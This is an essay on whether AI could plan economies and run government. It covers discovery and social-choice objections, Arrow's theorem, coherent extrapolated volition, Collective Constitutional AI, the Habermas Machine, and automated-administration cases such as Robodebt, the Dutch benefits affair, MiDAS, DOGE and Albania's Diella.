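The objection from discovery is that some of the facts a planner needs do not exist until people try things. Human Progress' *AI Can’t Replace Free Markets*, which Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke first published in the Wall Street Journal in July 2025, makes this objection to several recent proposals for AI planning. They argue that entrepreneurs create prices by betting their own money on what people will want, whereas an algorithm has only past data. They also argue that a simulated market cannot replace a real one because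 nobody in it gains or loses anything. In former socialist countries, they add, meaningful prices returned only after governments restored private exchange and stopped covering firms' losses.

The claim that AI cannot discover what nobody has imagined is too strong when applied to AGI. People also have only data from the past, and they still invent things. An AGI could do the same, and it could test its inventions by putting them on sale and dropping the ones that nobody bought. Governments have paid for important new technologies, including the network that became the internet.

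A single planner is a problem because it would also be the only judge of which ideas to try. More than twenty companies turned down Chester Carlson's photocopying process between 1939 and 1944, before a research institute agreed to develop it. Suppose each possible backer has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the merit in an unusual idea. The chance that at least one of 50 backers sees it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, if they judge independently, but still only 5 per cent if they are copies of one AI that all judge alike.

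A sensible planner would know this and could give separate budgets to AI systems with different training and opinions. But it would have to let them pursue projects it thought foolish, and accept the results when they succeeded. The more freedom it gave them, the more its economy would resemble a market with public owners. Real markets also fall short, because investors copy one another and people without money have little influence on what firms produce.

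### A benchmark for planners and markets

Theory alone cannot show how much these obstacles matter, so some researchers have run simulations. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a planner and two kinds of market run the same invented economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner sees demand with some error, uses the method from the steel and electricity example to calculate the output needed, and puts essential goods first. In the first kind of market, 140 firms adjust their output over ten rounds as prices respond to shortages. The second, a "meta-market", adds smoother prices and more backup supply.

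The program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, poor quality, corruption and pollution, and averages the results over 25 weightings of those losses. It uses ten "training" economies and five "holdout" economies set aside for a later check. A separate test simulates a fuel and transport crisis.

| Result (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
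|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five holdout economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet essential needs in the fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner won in every economy, whatever the weights. An automated search found no conditions in which the planner was beaten, though it ran only 18 steps in each of five types of economy. The search came closest when supplies were short. In that case, with one set of weights, the planner's loss was 96 per cent of the meta-market's.

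Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence for planning. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm. No firm may enter an empty sector, however profitable. The planner uses the full table of inputs, which the market's firms ignore. The score also counts the planner's total output as if consumers received all of it, including steel that other factories used up. The program sets violations of people's rights, an important part of the score, to zero for the planner in advance.

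The benchmark provides little evidence about honesty or discovery. In a separate test, people who exaggerated their needs did worse than those who told the truth, but mainly because the program compares each report with a fairly accurate estimate and heavily penalizes the difference. The benchmark models innovation only as a formula for losses, so neither planners nor firms can invent anything. Despite the title, it also does not test polycentric planning, in which many overlapping authorities decide independently within shared rules, because its regions supply information to the planner but make no decisions. Its best evidence is about computing, since the program solved the basic equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

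### Would an economy of AGIs outgrow its planner?

A planner with better computers might face a more complicated economy, because everyone else would have better computers too. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* predicts millions of AI agents that buy, sell and plan around one another. To organise such an economy perfectly, an AI would have to anticipate the decisions of others nearly as capable as itself, so more computing power would not make planning easier. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect more centralisation, concede that machines may create more situations for other machines to consider.

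Whether the planner falls behind depends partly on how fast the economy grows more complex. If the work of planning for *n* goods grows as *n*^3.5, computers 1,000 times as powerful would let the planner handle only about seven times as many goods in the same time. If the work grows in proportion to *n*, as it nearly does for sparse tables with fixed recipes, the planner could handle 1,000 times as many.

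So far, computing power has grown much faster than the range of goods. Amazon's American site offers several hundred million products by common estimates, perhaps 30 times the Soviet total of 1983. Even if the computation needed for planning grows as the number of products to the power 3.5, planning for that many would take about 150,000 times as much, and the fastest supercomputers have become more than a billion times as fast since 1983. The comparison is rough because Amazon lists many near-duplicates and few services. AGI could make the range of goods grow faster than computing power, for instance by designing a different product for every customer.

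Counting goods leaves out part of the argument, which is that agents react to the plan. Traders who learn how the planner sets the price of copper can buy it just before the price rises, so the planner has to predict what they will do. This is hard if there are many independent AIs of similar ability, as Marginal Revolution assumes. It would be much easier if one system were far more capable than the rest, or if the planner ran most of the other agents itself. The argument is therefore strong when the planner faces competing AGIs, but weak when the planner is a dominant superintelligence.

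A planner also doesn't have to predict every trade to be useful. A central bank sets interest rates without knowing who will take out a loan. A planner that wanted to control details could limit what people may make and sell until the economy was simple enough to manage, an extreme form of what the political scientist James Scott called legibility. The plan might then work as intended, but people would lose many of the new goods and methods that the AI agents could have given them.

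## Who would settle what an AI government should aim at?

Kantorovich's method finds the best production plan only after someone has decided how much weight to give each good. A superintelligence could solve the equations faster and with better data, but it would still need those weights. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to machines in 2012 with his "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's score, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

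Followers of Immanuel Kant think a fully rational being would recognise its moral duties by reasoning alone, so a clever enough machine might work out what a government ought to aim at. Even if they are right, a machine could understand a duty without acting on it, as people often do. Citizens would also struggle to tell whether the machine had found the moral truth or made a mistake. And morality probably doesn't settle some public choices, such as whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool.

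### Adding up what people want

A government could instead take its goals from the people it governs, but their preferences may not combine into a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three uses for a budget surplus.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
| Ben | Railway | Tax cut | Hospital |
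| Chloe | Tax cut | Hospital | Railway |

Ana and Chloe prefer the hospital to the railway, Ana and Ben prefer the railway to the tax cut, and Ben and Chloe prefer the tax cut to the hospital. Each policy loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

An AI that ran these votes could make any of the three options win by choosing the order. If the first vote is between the hospital and the railway, the hospital wins and then loses to the tax cut. Starting with the railway against the tax cut makes the hospital the final winner. If every ranking is equally likely, three voters produce a cycle in one case out of 18. On the same assumption, the chance that no option beats all the others in a very large electorate is about 9 per cent with three options and nearly half with ten. Real opinions are less random than this, and cycles seem to be rare in actual elections, but a government has far more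 than ten possible budgets to choose from.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all five conditions he set out.

| Condition | What it requires | Price of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Any opinions | The rule works whatever rankings people hold | The rule can fail when opinions don't fit an assumed pattern |
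| Consistency | The group ranks all the options, without cycles | Some choices stay undecided, or some people get a veto |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group | The group can end up with something that everyone likes less |
| Independence | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two | Adding or removing a third option can change the winner |
| No dictator | No one person's ranking always prevails | One person decides everything |

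More computing power cannot overcome a proof, but a government can choose which condition to relax. It can relax the first condition when everyone judges the options on a single scale, such as the size of a budget, and likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite. Majority voting then produces no cycles, and the middle voter's favourite wins. This works for deciding how much to spend, but usually not for deciding how to divide the money between hospitals, railways and tax cuts.

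Many voting systems give up independence. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. Three voters rank the hospital first, the railway second and the tax cut last, while two rank the railway first, the tax cut second and the hospital last. The railway wins by seven points to six, although three of the five voters prefer the hospital. Without the tax cut on the ballot, the hospital wins by three votes to two. Whoever put the tax cut on the ballot therefore changed the winner, even though the tax cut itself had no chance of winning.

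Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, which leave out how much people care. Suppose the voters score the options out of ten instead. Ana gives the hospital 10, the railway 6 and the tax cut 0. Ben gives the railway 10, the tax cut 3 and the hospital 0. Chloe gives the tax cut 10, the hospital 4 and the railway 0. The railway wins with 16 points, against 14 for the hospital and 13 for the tax cut. But the railway is Chloe's last choice, and if she raises her score for the hospital from 4 to 9, the hospital wins by 19 to 16.

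Adding up scores also assumes that Ana's ten means as much as Ben's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels does not escape Arrow's result unless one can also compare those strengths between people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) mentions both exaggeration and the difficulty of comparing people as drawbacks of using strengths of preference.

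An AI might limit exaggeration by inferring from people's behavior how much they care about something. Comparing how much different people care is harder, because even with perfect brain scans, someone would have to decide which readings from different people count as equal. Rough comparisons are still possible without an exact unit. For example, a broken leg is worse than a late train, and a government could settle some disputes on that basis.

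### One target, pursued hard

A government could avoid combining people's wishes by choosing one measurable goal and pursuing it as far as possible. Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how China's leaders tried something like this with officials they could not easily supervise. The leaders rewarded or sidelined provincial administrators based on measures such as GDP growth, and lower-level officials learned to manipulate the statistics.

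Better sensors might stop the cheating, but an honest official whose career depends on GDP still has a reason to approve a steelworks and ignore its smoke. A more capable planner can make this worse. Growth and welfare mostly rise together among ordinary policies, so a planner that searches only those does little harm. A more capable planner also searches unusual policies, and the highest-scoring ones often sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out.

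The computer scientist Benjamin Recht gives a harmless example, quoted in BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. When researchers calculated the cheapest adequate diet, they got flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk. They could have added rules about taste and variety, but someone has to think of each rule before the computer finds a diet that breaks it.

Many people would want more than happiness from a government. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports a poll by Blue Rose Research in which two-thirds of people rejected a carefree life in which AI looked after them as if they were pet dogs. The comparison to dogs makes people more likely to refuse, but six in ten also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm.

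### Weighing unlike goods

A government with several goals has to weigh them against one another. Farrell and Shalizi think that people who expect AI to replace bureaucracy overlook this, and they quote Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". They take their examples from the political scientist Herbert Simon. In the 1930s, the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that created public jobs, had to choose between reviving the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to balance military against civilian needs.

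Some invented figures show why. Suppose plan A creates 20,000 jobs this winter and adds $90 million to private spending next year. Plan B creates 50,000 jobs and adds $40 million, and plan C creates 15,000 jobs and adds $60 million. A computer can discard C, because A is better in both respects. B creates 30,000 more jobs than A but adds $50 million less, so B is better only if a job this winter is worth more than about $1,670 of spending next year. The figures don't include that value. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2024) likewise leaves the choice among such options to a decision-maker's preferences.

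An AI could still help a lot, for instance by finding a fourth plan that beats both A and B. It could also govern by weights that somebody gave it, as the AI-designed tax schemes in simulated economies do. But Farrell and Shalizi stress that new trade-offs keep arising at every level of an organisation as staff turn broad aims into specific decisions. A parliament that handed over one list of weights would soon have to add to it.

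Human governments also have to weigh different kinds of goods against each other, and they often do it badly. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the costs of more than 500 life-saving measures in the United States. The median medical measure cost about $19,000 for each year of life saved, while the median measure to control toxic substances cost about $2.8 million. Not all of these measures were in force, and there may be good reasons to spend more on dangers that people cannot avoid. But no legislature voted to value a year of life almost 150 times as highly when the danger was a toxic substance. An AI that had to state how much weight it gave each good could make such differences public.

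The trade-off argument therefore shows that someone has to choose the weights, and a government can do that openly, but it doesn't show that people would choose better weights than an AI. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its formula for allocating donor kidneys. The old formula relied on time spent waiting and expected years of life, and critics asked whether it was unfair to older patients and took enough account of urgency. The revision took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. The new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

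### Predicting what people would want

An AI government would need thousands of such formulas, so several researchers have looked for faster ways to supply goals. The most ambitious proposal came in 2004 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety. He suggested that, instead of asking people what they want, a superintelligence should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

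The AI would model everyone alive and predict what they would want if they knew more and had reflected further. It would act where those wishes strongly agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or where its predictions were uncertain. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid locking in the morals of one generation. For example, an AI that had taken its goals from the Europeans of 1700 might have protected slavery indefinitely.

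Nobody has built such a system, and it is hard to see how anyone could check its results. If a machine reported that people would accept a policy after a thousand years of reflection, no living person could confirm it. The answer may also depend on details of the method. Reading the Bible before Darwin may lead someone to different convictions than reading Darwin first, and Yudkowsky's formula doesn't specify the order. If the extrapolated people still disagreed, the AI would have to leave the matter alone or combine their rankings, and Arrow's theorem would apply to that combination too.

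Living people would decide very little under coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky considered adding a "last judge", who could look at the outcome and veto it but not change it. He later wrote that the scheme was not something to attempt with the first advanced AI.

### Letting the public write the principles

Anthropic has tried the more modest method of asking real people. It trains its models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then learns to prefer answers that fit them better. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write such a list, in an experiment they called Collective Constitutional AI.

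Participants used Polis, an online tool for writing short statements and voting on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept the statements that had support across different opinion groups, merged similar ones, and trained a model on the result.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, though the public gave more weight to objectivity and the needs of disabled people. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its commercial models.

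The method finds common goals partly by leaving out what people disagree about. For example, the final list omitted a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights. A government has to take a position on that when it sets taxes, even if a chatbot can manage without one. The principles also had no weights, so the training process determined what the model did when two of them conflicted. The public only advised, since the researchers set the threshold for agreement and edited the wording, and Anthropic was free to ignore the list.

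### A machine that drafts agreements

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine lets people vote on the result. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and returns the most promising drafts. The participants then rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winning draft in writing, and the system produces revised drafts for another vote.

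The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them from a convenience sample recruited online. In 75 groups, the machine competed with a human mediator, a participant who had some training and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Group members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Professional mediators might have done better, and these participants had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

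Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. But views converged in a similar way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

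Minorities made up 29 per cent of the average divided group. They had 29 per cent of the influence on the first statements and 36 per cent after the critiques, but opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population, who met online three times to discuss nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert evidence, and the machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could have agreed on a false statement.

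The team ran this replication itself, and no independent group appears to have repeated the main experiment. A related study, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), compared AI with novice human mediators. The AI was significantly better at reducing negative emotion, but the study found only marginal evidence that it helped people find deals that were better for both sides. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI facilitation may not reliably improve a group's performance, and that satisfied users have not necessarily reasoned well.

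That is a problem for the Habermas Machine because its only target is endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the machine's target, training data and voting method all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

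The Habermas Machine gives each predicted vote equal weight, which may be unfair when some people have much more to lose than others. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, want it to account for these differences. But its designers would then have to compare how much an issue matters to different people, a difficulty they avoided by using rankings.

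Larger groups bring further problems. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine designed to win endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in ten clusters. If each level passed on its majority view, 216 residents could prevail over the other 784 by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The machine is designed to find compromises instead of passing on majority views, so the risk should be smaller, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

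Of the three proposals, only the Habermas Machine leaves the decision to the participants, because a statement succeeds only if they endorse it. But the machine writes the drafts, which gives it some of the power over the agenda that the vote organiser has in Condorcet's example.

Keeping the decision with people also takes up their time. Each question took about 15 minutes, so asking every citizen 1,000 questions a year would take each of them 250 hours. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants', and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. People would keep control only if they checked what their representatives agreed to and could reverse it. A bad compromise over asylum policy would be even harder to spot than the bad prices people seem to have missed in Anthropic's trading experiment.

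## What has happened when governments have handed decisions to machines?

A government that has settled its aims still has to get officials to carry them out, and orders tend to lose accuracy on the way down. *Where We Are Headed* (Ball, 2025) describes this problem in companies, where an instruction from the chief executive passes through several ranks of managers, any of whom may misunderstand it, ignore it or carry it out half-heartedly. Ball expects AI agents to remove much of this loss, because a leader could give one order to millions of agents, which would all carry it out the same way.

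Suppose each rank passes on 90 per cent of an order correctly. After six ranks, about 53 per cent of the order (0.9⁶) is left. If news of the results comes back up through the same ranks with the same losses, about 28 per cent is left after the round trip.

| Accuracy at each rank | Left after six ranks | Left after the trip down and back |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% |

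The economist Gordon Tullock called this problem "whispering down the lane", according to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, and thought it got worse as messages grew more complicated. The calculation assumes that every rank loses the same share and that nobody restores what is lost. In practice, managers may correct a garbled order when they understand its purpose, or quietly soften a foolish one.

Ball connects the idea with the "unitary executive", the theory that an American president personally holds all the powers of the executive branch. He thinks AI could make such control possible in practice. He expects organisations run this way to be more efficient, but he isn't sure they would be better. They would also vary more, because so much would depend on the person at the top.

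### The case for an AI civil service

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) give the fullest account of what AGI could do for the state. They imagine AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual work. A government could replace an agency with a single vast system that copies itself as work comes in, or keep the traditional offices and ranks but put an AI in each post. They expect either approach to make work faster and decisions more consistent, since two human officials often treat similar cases differently.

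Better AI might also be fairer than the automation governments already have. The American tax agency uses software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. The agency picks them partly because fixed rules can check their simple returns, and these audits fall heavily on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could overlook trivial discrepancies and audit the complicated returns of the rich.

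Bullock and colleagues take the possible costs to liberty just as seriously. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. American drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty, and police rarely object. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the regulator made the company recall it. If cameras and AI applied the rule as strictly to people, they would punish drivers for something almost everyone does. Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement" and add that it might push legislators to repeal bad laws.

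Bullock and colleagues also worry about who would give the orders. If AI officials did exactly what they were told, a handful of people could run the whole state unless its designers deliberately spread control. Agencies that all relied on one model could make the same harmful mistake at the same time, and nobody can punish software the way they can punish an official. The paper uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which people stay free only while state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AGI could make the state too strong, or weaken it if private groups adopted the technology faster. Bullock and colleagues want people to keep meaningful oversight, and they present despotism as a danger to prevent rather than an acceptable trade-off.

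Much of the case for better administration by AGI follows from defining AGI as better at everything, since such an official would do better work. The evidence from existing systems is less encouraging. In one trial, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department had no clear procedure for following up the results and acted on them slowly and inconsistently.

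### What a chain of command leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi reply to this paper in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They object to treating bureaucracy mainly as a chain of command whose orders are imperfectly followed. Officials also adjust their goals to those of their superiors, peers and subordinates, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom thought central direction might account for only a small part of the coordination in government. Some of this adjustment requires weighing goals that have no common measure, and obeying orders does not help with that. Local officials who depart from their orders may also know something that their superiors do not.

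They also expect subordinates to manipulate whatever reports AI produces. If a minister asked a model to assess provincial officials from their files, the officials could have their staff write files that the model would rate highly. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those false figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

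Even an honest report leaves out information. Nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that merchants could trade it without inspecting every load. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2 per cent dirt. The owner of a grain elevator, where farmers' crops were stored, could buy some grain with 1 per cent dirt and some with 3 per cent, paying less for the dirtier grain, then mix equal amounts and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to explain what was wrong with such a technical system.

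James Scott calls a society legible when it has been simplified into categories and records so that a state can see and manage it. His first example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict how much timber their forests would yield, so foresters measured sample plots and drew up tables for a standard tree. They then replaced mixed woodland with even rows of trees, mainly Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut.

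The first crop grew very well. But the foresters had simplified the forest itself to match their tables, so villagers lost the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants that the tables left out. The new forests also had less of the undergrowth and variety that had kept the soil healthy. In the second or third generation of spruce, yields in some places fell by 20 to 30 per cent.

AI could record far more than those tables did. Farrell and Shalizi accept that language models could combine statistics from Washington with papers in a filing cabinet in Nebraska, or translate between branches of the armed forces that use different terms. But they argue that any statistical model trades accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. An official who meets an unusual case may rethink what the policy means, whereas an algorithm may assign it to one of the usual categories with high confidence.

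This last objection is weaker against AGI than against older software. The comparison of officials with algorithms comes from a 2019 paper, written before language models could ask a claimant a follow-up question. People also handle unusual cases badly, and an AI that handled them much worse than skilled officials would not be AGI. The objection about manipulated reports still applies, because even a very capable model can be misled by files it cannot check. Farrell and Shalizi offer only a "hesitant bet" that AI will give leaders less control than critics fear and supporters hope.

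### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. When the two didn't match, the software commonly spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the difference as undeclared income, unless the person could supply old payslips or bank statements.

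Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The software would average her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then count A$13,000 as unreported income from her time on benefits and issue a demand for her to repay most of those benefits. The error came from the averaging, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money.

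At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously checked in a year. It wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and collected about A$750 million before the government agreed to refund the money. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

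People inside the government saw the problem early. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging did not appear to fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was taking money people did not owe. That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, few people heard of them. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued, sued in the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful.

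### The Dutch benefits affair and MiDAS

The Dutch childcare benefits affair combined a harsh legal rule with a machine that helped choose whom to investigate. Parents received an allowance towards childcare and paid part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their whole share, the tax authority demanded the full year's allowance back. A parent who was €100 short on their own share could have to repay a €10,000 allowance in full.

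From 2013 the authority also used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output did not show why a score was high. The officials themselves then stopped payments and demanded repayment, often from parents who had made a small mistake or none at all.

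Parents' lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years uncovering what had happened. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, decided that the law allowed smaller repayments. The data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Without the model, the choice of suspects would have been fairer, but the people officials investigated would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

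In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find people guilty of fraud without human review. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread income evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within about ten days, it could find them guilty. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 before interest.

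The agency could seize wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned they had been accused when it did. Lawyers for claimants noticed a large number of weak cases and sued in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year and later reviewed its decisions.

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
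| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 false findings. Human involvement seems to have reduced the error rate considerably, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. The remaining error rate was still one that no court would tolerate. Staff are a poor safeguard when they see a file already marked as fraud and have little time or reason to doubt it.

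### Two cases that went better

These cases became famous because they went so badly, so we can't infer much from them about how often automation fails. Since 2015 Austria has paid its family allowance after most births without waiting for parents to apply. When a registry office records a birth, software checks the family's details in the state's databases, and the tax office pays. If a detail is missing, the office writes to the parents.

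Austria's rule is about as simple as Robodebt's, but it works because the records contain the fact it depends on. A birth certificate shows that a child exists, whereas Robodebt relied on annual income, which does not show what someone earned in March. Austria also asks for missing information instead of issuing a debt.

Togo is a harder test because its government used machine learning to make uncertain judgements. During the pandemic, it wanted to send cash to poor people in the countryside but had no register of incomes. Working with researchers, it used satellite images to find the poorest districts. A model trained on a survey of other phone subscribers then used residents' mobile phone activity to estimate how poor they were. People registered by phone, and those the model estimated to be poor enough received payments by phone too.

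Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated the scheme in 2022 and found that it wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the government's other options, which would have relied on where people lived. A full register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one. The model also missed people without phones. It is fairer to compare the scheme with the options the government had than with a perfect one, and by that comparison it was an improvement. A wrong decision meant that someone missed out on help, which can be serious for a poor family, but it did not leave them with a debt or an accusation of fraud.

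### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that he promised it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama as later saying that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, which he thought useful in "a country of cousins".

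Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, helping people obtain official documents. The national information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Despite its title, Diella is an instrument in the sense used earlier for AI in government. TRT World describes it as a supervised workflow tool, and there is no good public evidence that it has ever awarded a contract by itself.

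Diella's face and voice belong to the actress Anila Bisha, whose contract covered only the portal and expired on 31 December 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. She sued, and Ta Nea reports that she is asking for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to continue. The government called the lawsuit absurd.

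More seriously, by Diella's first anniversary investigators were looking into whether the agency that built it had rigged tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which remains an allegation. The investigation concerns people at the agency, not decisions made by the software.

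It still exposes a weakness in Rama's argument. Nobody can bribe software, but they can bribe the people who write its criteria, supply its data or hire its contractors. Rama's claims have also become more modest. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

### American agencies and Emirati laws

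The United States uses AI much more widely, though mostly for narrower jobs. Its federal inventory listed more than 1,000 uses in 2023 and about twice as many for 2024. These uses include translating documents, forecasting crop yields and flagging possible fraud. Bullock and colleagues found that most uses produced or simplified data or supported human decisions, and that none was an agent carrying out varied, complex tasks by itself.

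The government has since pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. In 2025 its purchasing arm made deals giving agencies access to leading chatbots for a dollar or less. A White House memorandum of April 2025 set extra rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce testing, human oversight and a way to appeal, though they could grant themselves waivers.

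The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in early 2025, shows the risk of moving too quickly. One of its engineers used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. ProPublica reported that the model read only the opening part of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Staff were supposed to check its list but had little time. The government was also losing experts before anyone had shown that AI could replace them. Farrell and Shalizi recall asking someone close to DOGE whether dismissing so many experts would harm national security, and being told that it didn't matter because AGI would arrive in 2026.

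In January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI tools to review requests for certain treatments. A qualified clinician has to approve any refusal, so people remain responsible. But the companies earn a share of the money their reviews save, which gives them a reason to refuse more. A more accurate model would not remove that incentive, and might make it easier to find a plausible reason to refuse.

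The United Arab Emirates has given AI a part in making law. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services. AI would use the combined data to track the effects of laws and suggest changes. The government forecast that this would make law-making up to 70 per cent faster. It also announced that an AI system would serve as a non-voting adviser to the cabinet from January 2026.

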